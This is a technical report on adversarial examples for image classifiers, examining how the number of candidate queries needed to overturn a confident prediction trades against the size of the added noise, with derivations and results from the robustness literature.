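# The cost of finding adversarial examples for confidently classified images, and how it trades against visible noise

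## Confidence, distortion and search cost

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the change is typically faint noise spread over the pixels, and a person can still recognise the picture. Finding noise that works takes effort because the searcher has to run the classifier repeatedly on altered copies of the image. The effort depends on the image, how much the searcher knows about the classifier, and how visible the noise is allowed to be.

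Inputs built to fool a classifier are older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups of researchers got spam past linear filters. The spam attacks could rewrite much of a message. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that tiny changes are enough for images, and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image and every network they tried, they found a barely altered copy that the network got wrong. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, they had expected that changing a network's answer would take obvious changes to the object or its background. On AlexNet, an early deep image network, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 grey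 levels in an ordinary image file. Biggio and colleagues, who came from spam and malware detection, independently reached a similar method, also in 2013.

Szegedy's group solved an optimisation problem for each image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the work to a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes once how the classifier's error responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error. They argued that the method works because many invisible changes can add up to a different answer. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, moving every value by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

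### From pixels to a probability

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale picture and three per pixel for a colour one. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

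Suppose a classifier's logits for cat, fox and dog are 6, 2 and 1. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so the classifier predicts "cat". Its confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts for the original image, is 97.6%. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits, here 4. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds between those two classes by e, so a gap of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. When confidence is near 100%, the gap distinguishes images much better than the percentage does. If the cat logit rose from 6 to 10, the gap would double to 8, but confidence would rise only from 97.6% to 99.95%.

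Confidence in this sense is not the chance that the prediction is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the probabilities produced by networks of that period did not represent true probabilities. Earlier studies mostly found overconfidence, whereas *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer image models lean towards underconfidence on the kind of images they were trained on. More accurate models are not necessarily better calibrated. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. A Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an error of 0.038. Two models that both report 90% confidence may therefore have different chances of being right.

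The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. The two leading logits tie there, so the gap between them is zero. The boundary distance, D, is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call the distance the "input margin" and the gap the "logit margin". Measuring the gap takes one run of the classifier. Computing the distance exactly is intractable for deep networks in general, so testers estimate it by attacking the classifier. The size of the change in any adversarial example they find is an upper limit on D. A search that finds nothing gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. Proving a lower limit is possible for some networks, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it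 is substantially harder in practice.

Some images are misclassified before they are altered, and papers differ in whether they count them. Carlini and Wagner define success by the true label, so for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, their easiest attack needs a change of zero on the other 20% of images. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) starts only from correctly classified images. For the same classifier and attack, an average change that includes the zeros will be lower than one that leaves them out.

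### Measuring the perturbation

The perturbation is the change added to the image, pixel value by pixel value, and its size is the distortion. Three measures of size are in common use. Take a greyscale image of four pixels with the values 120, 200, 64 and 30, and three ways of changing it, in grey levels:

| Change to the four pixels | L2 (overall length) | L∞ (largest change) | L0 (values changed) |
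|---|---|---|---|
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| +8, 0, −6, 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| +5, −5, +5, −5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which in the middle row is √(64 + 36) = 10. All three perturbations have the same L2 norm, although the top row changes only one pixel and the bottom row spreads the change thinly. Papers usually divide pixel values by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, so an L2 norm of 10 grey levels becomes 0.039. L0 is ambiguous for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, while counting changed values could give up to three for the same pixel.

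Most tests limit the distortion to a maximum called epsilon (ε), and the most familiar limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255. This lets every value in the image rise or fall by up to 8 grey levels at once. If all of them change by the full amount, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.7 on the 0-to-1 scale for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and about 12.2 for a 224 by 224 image. Comparing distortions measured in different norms therefore requires knowing the image size.

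These ceilings are conventions. Goodfellow (2018) points out that the field has no agreed definition of an adversarial example, and prefers to define one as any input designed to cause a mistake, even if the perturbation isn't small. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people can see a given amount of noise.

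### What a search spends

A candidate is one perturbed image that a search tries. What the searcher learns from each candidate depends on the access.

A searcher with gradient access has the model itself. A forward pass computes the logits for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would help or hurt the attack. The search cost is the total number of forward and backward passes. Published attacks often report iterations instead, but *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is misleading because some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others use many more by restarting several times or tuning their own settings along the way. The benchmark wraps the model in a counter that records every pass and stops the attack when a fixed budget runs out.

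With score-based access, the searcher can only submit images and read the probabilities that come back. Each image submitted and answer received counts as one query, and the search is measured in queries. The searcher is no longer given a direction in which to change the image, but can still see that a change lowered the confidence from, say, 97.6% to 97.1%, and keep it. Here too an iteration may take several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* notes, so iteration counts and query counts are not interchangeable. Outside a laboratory, each query can take time and money, which is why *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats the number of queries as an important measure of an attack's efficiency.

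With label-only access, an attacker sees only the predicted class. Small changes to a confidently classified image leave that class unchanged, so they don't show which direction to search in. Searches therefore usually start, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes, from a reference image that already has the wrong label, and use queries to shrink its difference from the original. Because the image is misclassified from the outset, the number of queries needed is meaningful only for a fixed distortion threshold that counts as success.

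*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) did not consider attacks of more than 100,000 queries unusual, but by 2025 NIST described recent techniques as typically needing fewer than 1,000. A searcher can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and then use it on the target. This saves queries to the target but moves work to the substitute, and that work is part of the search cost.

The size of the perturbation also depends on the goal of the search. An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted search needs a specific one. In the example with three logits, changing "cat" to any other class requires closing the gap of 4 between "cat" and "fox", while changing it to "dog" requires closing a gap of 5 and also raising "dog" above "fox". The smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class is always at least as large as the smallest one that causes any misclassification.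 How much larger it is depends on the chosen class, so a result for one goal doesn't carry over to another, and Carlini and Wagner report the easiest target, the hardest and a random one separately.

Cost and distortion are linked in all of these settings. Cinà and colleagues divide gradient attacks into those that look for the worst error within a fixed ε and those that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Either kind can supply points for a cost-distortion curve, which plots the smallest distortion found against the search cost. The curve can only fall or stay level as the cost grows, because the search can keep its best result so far.

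### Two meanings of "high confidence"

In much of the literature, a "high-confidence adversarial example" is an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence, whether or not it classified the original confidently. In the field's best-known example, by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it "gibbon" after the addition of noise too faint to see. KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for the panda and 99.3% for the gibbon. The wrong answer was very confident, but the original prediction was hesitant, so the example is almost no evidence of how hard it is to overturn a confident prediction.

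An attacker can choose to seek high confidence in the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ, for how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the next highest. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that at κ = 0 the altered image is so close to the boundary that a slight further change may undo the error. A higher κ pushes the image deeper into the wrong class but requires more distortion. *Wild Patterns* recommends this more aggressive kind of attack for security testing because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary. That is reasonable for judging a defence, but as a measure of how much harder the original confidence makes an attack, it combines the effort of reaching the boundary with the effort of going beyond it. In this report, "confidence" on its own therefore means confidence in the original prediction.

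### The exchange between candidates and noise

To change a prediction, a search has to close the logit gap. A wide gap seems to require either a larger perturbation or a better-aimed one, and finding a better-aimed one means testing more candidates. Undirected noise can substitute for searching, but only poorly. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 that reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, fooled the same network on only 5% of the digits.

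*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* rests on the intuition that when an image is close to the decision boundary, the choice of direction hardly matters. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, describe some images that cross the boundary after a few steps of an attack and others that take significantly more, and they attribute the difference to distance from the boundary. This does not establish that the more distant images are the ones classified confidently.

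Confidence cannot determine D across different models. Doubling every logit in the cat example raises the confidence from 97.6% to 99.96%, but the predicted class of every possible image stays the same, so the boundary does not move and D is unchanged. Even within one model, confidence may be only loosely related to D. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) fitted a curve for the perturbation to expect at each level of confidence. They then searched for images that needed less, because they suspected that the model's confidence in those images was misplaced.

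The comparison therefore has to be between images within a single model, with the access and the goal held constant. It should test whether more confident predictions take more candidates to overturn at a fixed ε, and whether they take more noise at a fixed number of candidates. If both are true, it should also measure how many fewer candidates are needed for each additional grey level of noise.

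## Predicting the number of candidates from confidence and noise level

A simplified classifier is enough to predict how many candidates a search needs. It has two classes, and its logit gap shrinks at a constant rate as an image moves towards the decision boundary. Confidence determines the gap, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the distance D to the boundary. The number of candidates then depends only on D and the noise level. Several groups have measured how far real networks depart from these assumptions.

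### From confidence to distance

With two classes, the predicted class has probability p and its rival 1 − p. Since each unit of logit gap multiplies the odds by e, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2, a confidence of 0.99 to 4.6, and a confidence of 0.999 to 6.9. Each additional nine in the confidence adds about 2.3 to the gap.

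With more than two classes, the same confidence allows a range of gaps, and the two-class formula gives the smallest. Suppose a ten-class model is 99% confident. If a single rival holds the remaining 1%, the gap is 4.6, as before. If the nine rivals share it equally, the gap is 6.8. In a model with 1,000 classes, the gap at the same confidence could be as high as 11.5.

To turn the gap into a distance, we need to know how quickly it shrinks. The gradient of the gap lists how fast the gap changes as each pixel value rises. The length of this gradient (its L2 norm) is the slope, which is the rate at which the gap falls when the image moves in the most effective direction. If the slope stays the same all the way to the boundary, then

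D = gap / slope

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula for linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The formula is exact for linear classifiers but a first-order approximation for neural networks, because the slope of a network's score may change as the image moves away from the original.

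With a slope of 9 and pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, the three confidences give distances of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.77. These changes are small. In a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread equally across all the values changes each one by only 2.3 grey levels, well within the familiar limit of 8.

D depends on the slope as much as on the gap. Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibrated confidence, divides every logit by a constant T. This changes the confidence but not D, because it divides both the gap and the slope by T. With T = 2, the confidence of the image at 99% falls to 91%. Its gap is now 2.3 and its slope 4.5, so its distance is still 0.51.

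Within one model, confidence ranks images by their distance to the decision boundary only if their slopes are similar. An image at 99% confidence with a slope of 20 is slightly closer to the boundary (0.23) than an image at 90% confidence with a slope of 9 (0.24).

With several classes, each other class has its own gap and slope, and D is the smallest of the resulting distances. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. In the earlier example with cat, fox and dog, the gaps to fox and dog were 4 and 5. If the slopes are 8 and 12.5, the boundary with fox lies at 0.5 and the boundary with dog at 0.4, so the smallest successful perturbation changes the classification from cat to dog.

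### Blind noise against a flat boundary

The simplest search adds random noise to the original image, runs the classifier, and repeats with new noise until the label changes. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones, so the search needs only the predicted label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on each pixel value, and the boundary is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary helps. The rest slides the image parallel to it. The useful part is a single Gaussian number whose standard deviation is also σ, however many pixels the image has, and the candidate succeeds if that number exceeds D. So

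chance of success = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The average number of candidates is one divided by this chance:

| Confidence | D at slope 9 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 160 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 3.5 million | 160 | 21 |
| 0.999 | 0.75 | 3 × 10¹³ | 11,000 | 160 |

At σ = 0.1, going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies the number of candidates by about 22,000, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by another nine million. The growth accelerates because the number of candidates rises roughly as e to the power of (D/σ)²/2, and this exponent grows with the square of the distance D. The prediction is therefore sensitive to small changes in D. Using the unrounded distance of 0.511 for the middle row, instead of 0.5, raises the prediction from 3.5 million to about 6 million.

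More noise reduces the number of candidates just as steeply. Doubling σ to 0.2 brings the image at D = 0.5 back to 160 candidates, because the number depends only on the ratio D/σ. To keep that number constant, σ must rise in proportion to D.

The noise in these examples is strong. At σ = 0.1, a typical pixel value changes by about 25 grey levels, and the whole perturbation has a length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For n = 3,072 that is 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary when D is 0.5. Almost all of this noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, which does not help it cross. Testing more candidates reduces the length only slowly. For D = 0.5, increasing the number of candidates from 160 to 3.5 million halves the length from 11 to 5.5, but increasing it further to 3 × 10¹³ only reduces the length to 3.7.

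These figures are averages, and one search in twenty needs more than three times as many candidates. A failed search can also be used to estimate the distance to the boundary. If 10,000 candidates at σ = 0.1 all keep the original label, each candidate's chance of success is probably below 3 in 10,000, so a flat boundary would be at least 0.34 away. If the boundary is curved, there could still be a closer error in a region that the noise seldom reaches.

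### How well the flat-boundary formula fits real networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the formula by using the error rate in noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. For each test image they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. A flat boundary would lie 2.33σ from the image. For a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph with 3,072 values), a σ of 0.1 gives noise of length 5.54 but a predicted distance of only 0.23. They compared the predicted distance with that of the nearest error they could find by projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

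The networks were ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, versions trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples. Most results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 images, lay close to the line expected for a flat decision boundary. The adversarially trained network was furthest from this line, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise predicted.

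An adversarially trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did not fit the pattern. It resisted small perturbations, but with random noise at σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. An attacker would therefore need few samples of such noise to fool the adversarially trained network.

Individual images also deviate from the medians. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the boundary predicted from the share of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle" was at 0.246. A targeted attack reached that class at 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached "indri" at 0.024. A prediction based on one rival class can therefore overstate D by a factor of ten.

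For one CIFAR-10 image in the paper's appendix, the network gave the correct class a probability of 99.9995%, which means a gap of at least 12.2. With a slope of 9, D would be about 1.4, and blind noise at σ = 0.05 would have no realistic chance of fooling the network. About 1.7% of such noisy copies did fool it, so a search would need around 60 candidates. The flat-boundary formula works well for this image. From an error rate of 1.7%, it predicts a distance of 0.106, and the attack found an error at 0.12. The conversion from confidence to distance fails because the average slope on the way to that error was at least 100, rather than 9.

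For the same image, Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of the random errors and obtained another error, at a distance of 0.33. Noise at σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, so averaging removed most of it. Every successful candidate has moved towards the boundary, and averaging preserves this shared movement while the rest of the noise cancels. A searcher who has collected many errors, each found only after trying many candidates, can therefore combine them into one much fainter perturbation.

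The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of this picture without assuming a flat boundary. It implies that if a network errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ less than half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat. The inequality bounds distances from the noisy copies, so it does not limit D for the clean image.

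Ford's comparison at a 1% error rate corresponds to searches of about 100 candidates. The worked example's figure of 160 is close to that, but 3.5 million and 3 × 10¹³ are extrapolations far into the tail of the distribution, where a slight bend in the boundary can change the predicted number by orders of magnitude.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes how far an image must move in a single random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is flat enough, this distance is about √n times D. For a CIFAR-10 image √n is 55, so an image at D = 0.5 would have to move about 28. The blind search in the worked example needs a length of only 11 because it tries 160 directions and keeps the one that points most directly at the boundary.

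The earlier paper by Fawzi and colleagues reports tests of classifiers on handwritten fours and fives. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation averaged 0.08 in length, and the noise that flipped 1% of labels averaged 0.97, which is 12 times as long. The flat-boundary formula predicts the same ratio, since the images have 784 values and √784/2.33 is 12. For classifiers built on second- and third-degree polynomials, whose boundaries can curve, the ratios were about 11.3 and 10.5.

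Blind noise becomes less efficient as images get larger. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that if the noise stays a fixed multiple of D, its chance of crossing a flat boundary falls exponentially with the number of pixel values. They also tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image for which a gradient attack had fooled the network. In two-class CIFAR-10 problems, noise up to five times as long as the attack's perturbation fooled the network on 2.57% of test images, and noise up to ten times as long fooled it on 40.57%. On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many values, noise up to ten times as long worked on 2.5% of images for one network and 1.4% for another.

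The results follow the formula's trend, but the success rate is much higher than the formula predicts. If the attack's distortion were the true D, noise ten times as long would succeed about once in 70 million tries on a CIFAR-10 image. Two thousand tries would then fool the network on about 0.003% of images, but the measured rate was 40.57%. Curved boundaries may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the experiment overstated D by measuring distance along a single attack direction. The number of tries needed rises so steeply with D that an overstatement of about 60% would be enough to produce the 40.57%. An estimate of the number of tries blind search needs is therefore likely to be too high if it is based on an attack's distortion, possibly by orders of magnitude.

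Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, avoid the attack by combining the two formulas. With two classes, the chance that a noisy copy crosses the boundary becomes

chance of success ≈ Φ(−gap / (σ × slope))

which takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute. With more classes, one noisy copy can cross several boundaries at once, and adding up the separate chances would count it more than once. Their general version corrects for this by taking account of the angles between the boundaries.

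They compared the estimates with 10,000 noisy samples per image. On a CIFAR-10 network, the estimates were accurate for small σ and got worse as σ grew. This is consistent with a bound they prove for quadratic boundaries, where the error rises with both the noise and the curvature. Averaging the gap and slope over noisy copies, instead of using their values at the original image, improved the estimates, and about five copies were enough. The softmax probability alone was a poor substitute, though in theory it can match the true chance when the boundaries are perpendicular and all the slopes are equal.

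### Search guided by scores

A search that can see scores can use those of failed candidates to choose the next ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of search with blind sampling on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 specified properties of the network had counterexamples. Blind sampling found none for eight of these properties, even with ten billion samples per property, while the guided search found at least one for all 172. A typical guided run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for blind sampling.

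Adaptive multi-level splitting starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% closest to an error, which sets a threshold. It refills the pool with copies of these, moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the threshold, and then raises the threshold. Each round covers a factor of ten in probability, so reaching an error with odds of one in 3 × 10¹³ takes about 14 rounds. With the published settings, that would require a little over 10⁸ runs of the network. The errors it finds are still samples of the original noise, so the noise is just as visible as in random sampling.

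*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* describes SimBA, a guided search that builds up a smaller perturbation step by step. SimBA draws directions at random from a mutually perpendicular set and takes a step of fixed size along each one. It keeps the step if the probability of the original class falls, and otherwise tries the opposite step. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* shows that T kept steps of size s produce a perturbation of length s√T, so a smaller step size allows quadratically more steps within the same length. It does not derive how many steps an image at a given distance needs.

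On a linear model, a short calculation supplies an answer. It is an illustrative derivation and not a published result.

1. A step of size s lowers the gap by s × slope × |c|, where c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. One of the two signs always lowers the gap, so the search keeps one step in every direction.
2. For a random direction among n dimensions, c is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. The average of |c| is then √(2/πn).
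3. After k directions the gap has fallen by about k × s × slope × √(2/πn). The search reaches the boundary when this equals the original gap, which is D × slope. The slope cancels, leaving s = (D/k) × √(πn/2).
4. Because the steps are perpendicular, the total distortion is s√k.

Putting the last two lines together gives

distortion ≈ D × √(πn / 2k)

For n = 3,072 and a permitted distortion of 0.78, an image at distance D = 0.25 needs 500 directions and one at D = 0.5 needs 2,000. Doubling the distance or halving the permitted distortion quadruples the number of directions, so an image at D = 0.25 also needs 2,000 if the distortion is limited to 0.39. Each direction takes one query if the first sign works and two if it doesn't, for an average of 1.5 on a linear model. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports averages between 1.4 and 1.5 on real networks.

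An image with n values has only n perpendicular directions, so k cannot exceed n. When the search has used all n, the distortion is still √(π/2), or about 1.25, times D. For the image at D = 0.75, a distortion of 0.78 would require 4,500 directions, but only 3,072 exist, so the smallest distortion this search can reach is 0.94.

The difference from blind noise is clearest when both searches may use the same amount of noise:

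| D | Blind noise of length 5.5: candidates | Guided search, distortion 5.5: directions | Guided search, distortion 0.78: directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 160 | 10 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 million | 39 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 3 × 10¹³ | 88 | out of reach |

Tripling the distance multiplies the number of candidates by nine for the guided search and by about 200 billion for blind noise. The short searches in the third column need directions that spread over the whole image, such as smooth wave patterns. Changing single pixels would not work there, because each of the ten steps would have to change a pixel by more than the full range from black to white.

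The factor of 1.25 arises because the search takes equally large steps in useful and nearly useless directions. If it first measured how much each direction lowers the gap and sized its steps in proportion, the distortion would fall to D × √(n/k). This is the smallest perturbation that can close the gap in a linear model using k random directions, and Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016 that the formula also holds approximately for nonlinear classifiers with sufficiently flat boundaries. With proportional steps, a distortion of 0.78 at D = 0.25 would take about 320 directions instead of 500.

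They tested this square-root rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When they restricted the perturbation to a random quarter of the dimensions, its average size was within 1% of the prediction. With a hundredth of the dimensions, it was 4% to 10% above the prediction. This is good evidence that the quadratic trade-off between the number of directions and distortion also holds beyond linear models. However, the result concerns the best perturbation in those directions, not the number of queries a search needs to find it.

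A similar exchange is possible with label-only access. *SurFree* (2020) starts from a point on the boundary and takes one new perpendicular direction at a time. In the plane formed by that direction and the current perturbation, it moves to the boundary point closest to the original image. If the boundary is flat, repeating this step converges to the smallest possible distortion. A label shows only which side of the boundary a candidate is on, so locating the boundary in each plane can take several queries.

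During a guided search, curvature can change the slope as the image moves, so a step that helped at the start may be useless or harmful near the boundary. The search can finish early if the boundary bends towards the image, but needs more steps or more noise if it bends away. Some directions may not help with either sign. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* found that, for an ImageNet network, 73% of single-pixel directions lowered the probability with one sign or the other, compared with 98% of smooth, low-frequency patterns. On a linear model, both figures would be essentially 100%. However, the average fall in probability was nearly proportional to the step size, so a linear approximation is a reasonable guide to individual steps.

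For their guarantee to hold, Fawzi and colleagues require the boundary to be flat enough that the largest ball touching it from either side, without crossing it, has a radius of at least about 5n/k times D. For a single random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, this minimum is more than 15,000 times D, but for 500 directions it is only about 30 times D. The guarantee therefore allows much more curvature when the search uses many directions. They check curvature directly only in two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries look nearly straight except where the regions of two rival classes meet.

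Score-based access also requires precise scores. At 99% confidence, one of the 2,000 steps in the example lowers the gap by about 0.0023, which changes the probability by roughly 0.00002. If a service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, the searcher will see no change. Gradient access removes this difficulty because one backward pass gives the slope in every direction. On a linear model, the searcher can then step straight to the boundary, whatever the confidence.

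### Lower limits on the number of queries

The query counts so far are for particular methods, and a cleverer search might need fewer. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) looks for limits that apply to every possible search. Its attacker sees only labels, does not know the training data, and has unlimited computing power. The query complexity is the number of queries this attacker needs to do at least half as much damage as the best possible attack, measured over the whole distribution of inputs.

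Their main result relates the number of queries an attacker needs to how unpredictable the classifier's errors are. If different training sets would put the errors in very different places, the attacker has to use queries to find them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an extreme case because its boundary depends on the position of every example. For a simple two-class problem in the plane, they prove that the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If a straight line separates the same two classes, the attacker can locate two points on the line by repeated halving, and the number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data.

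They study a small network that classifies points in d dimensions and whose boundary is an ellipsoid. In a simplified version of the problem, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. For the network itself, they conjecture that roughly d² queries are enough, because about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid. They also conjecture that the number of queries for linear classifiers grows as some power of d, not exponentially. Guided search on a linear model fits this expectation, since it runs out of new directions after trying n.

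Another of their bounds relates the number of queries an attacker needs to the classifier's accuracy. It assumes that no input near the data is especially prone to error across different training sets. Under that assumption, attacking a classifier with an error rate of 2⁻ᵏ takes a number of queries at least proportional to k. The bound is weak at ordinary error rates. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs and an attack could raise that to 50%, the formula gives about four queries (with base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1).

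They also analyse a defence that adds randomness to an existing classifier. With this defence, the number of queries an attacker is guaranteed to need grows in inverse proportion to the permitted perturbation, so halving the perturbation at least doubles that number. Guided search on a linear model needs four times as many queries for the same reduction.

None of these bounds includes confidence, so they cannot establish that a confidently classified image takes more queries to attack than one classified with low confidence. They also apply to an attack on the whole distribution, in which the attacker can use what one query reveals to attack many images. They set no minimum for a single image, because the first candidate may succeed by luck.

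## Finding the smallest distortion when gradients are available

The formulas for blind and guided search both need the boundary distance D. An evaluator with access to the model can estimate D with gradients, so a test should start there. One backward pass gives the slope in every direction, so gradient methods usually find smaller distortions with less work than searches that use only scores. D may be smaller still than the distortion they find, but their results give an upper limit on it and a baseline for other searches. If a gradient search changes an image's classification with a distortion of 0.5 and a score-based search needs 1.5, at least two-thirds of the larger distortion is due to the search rather than the image.

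### One step or many within a fixed ε

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass. On a linear classifier, it is the best possible attack under an L∞ limit. The smallest L∞ distortion is then the logit gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

A network's gradient changes as the image changes, and a single step cannot adjust to this. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out that the step's fixed size also leaves most of the permitted region unexplored. A single step can also overshoot the decision boundary. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%, which suggests that many of them were well past the boundary.

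The iterative version takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Carlini and Wagner compared both versions with their own method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and looked for the smallest ε that worked. When any wrong class counted as success, all three methods succeeded on every image with an average L∞ distortion of 0.004, or about one grey level. With randomly chosen target classes, the single step succeeded on only 2% of images, however large the ε. The iterative version succeeded on 99% with an average distortion of 0.01, and Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.006. One step may therefore be enough for an untargeted attack on an undefended network, but it gives a poor estimate of the distortion needed to reach a particular class.

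Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), does the same but can start from a random point within ε of the image. The correction back to the limit has to happen during the search. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studied attacks that limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and also capped the change to any single value. Enforcing the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation.

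The 2017 paper found that the classifier's error under PGD levels off after a few steps, and that 100,000 random starts ended at similar error values. But two starts that reach similar error values can still end on different sides of the decision boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a 100-step attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 random restarts of 100 steps, which take up to 200,000 passes per image, accuracy was about four percentage points lower, at 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 test images. The different test sets may explain part of the drop, but for some images success probably depended on the starting point.

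### Methods that minimise the distortion

DeepFool, an early minimum-norm method, applies the formula D = gap / slope repeatedly. It treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest predicted boundary, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the class changes. It needs little computation, but it stops at the first adversarial example it finds, even if a closer one exists.

Carlini and Wagner's search balances distortion against misclassification. For a chosen target class, it minimises

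distortion² + c × shortfall

where the shortfall is how far the target's logit lies below the highest other logit, and is zero once the target leads. The method uses logits because probabilities close to 100% leave almost no gradient to follow. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too small, the image stays near the original and keeps its class. If c is too large, the search rushes across the boundary by whatever route lowers the shortfall fastest, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with more distortion.

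The best value differs between images, so the search has to find it. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or about 400,000 passes per image, though in 92% of cases 1,000 steps were enough to get within 5% of the final result. On Inception v3, the untargeted search produced an average L2 distortion of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of such an image, 0.32 is about a sixth of a grey level per value. An image file stores only whole grey levels, so rounding can undo a perturbation this faint. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded their images and repaired any failures by adjusting one value at a time. An evaluator should likewise measure the distortion of the rounded image.

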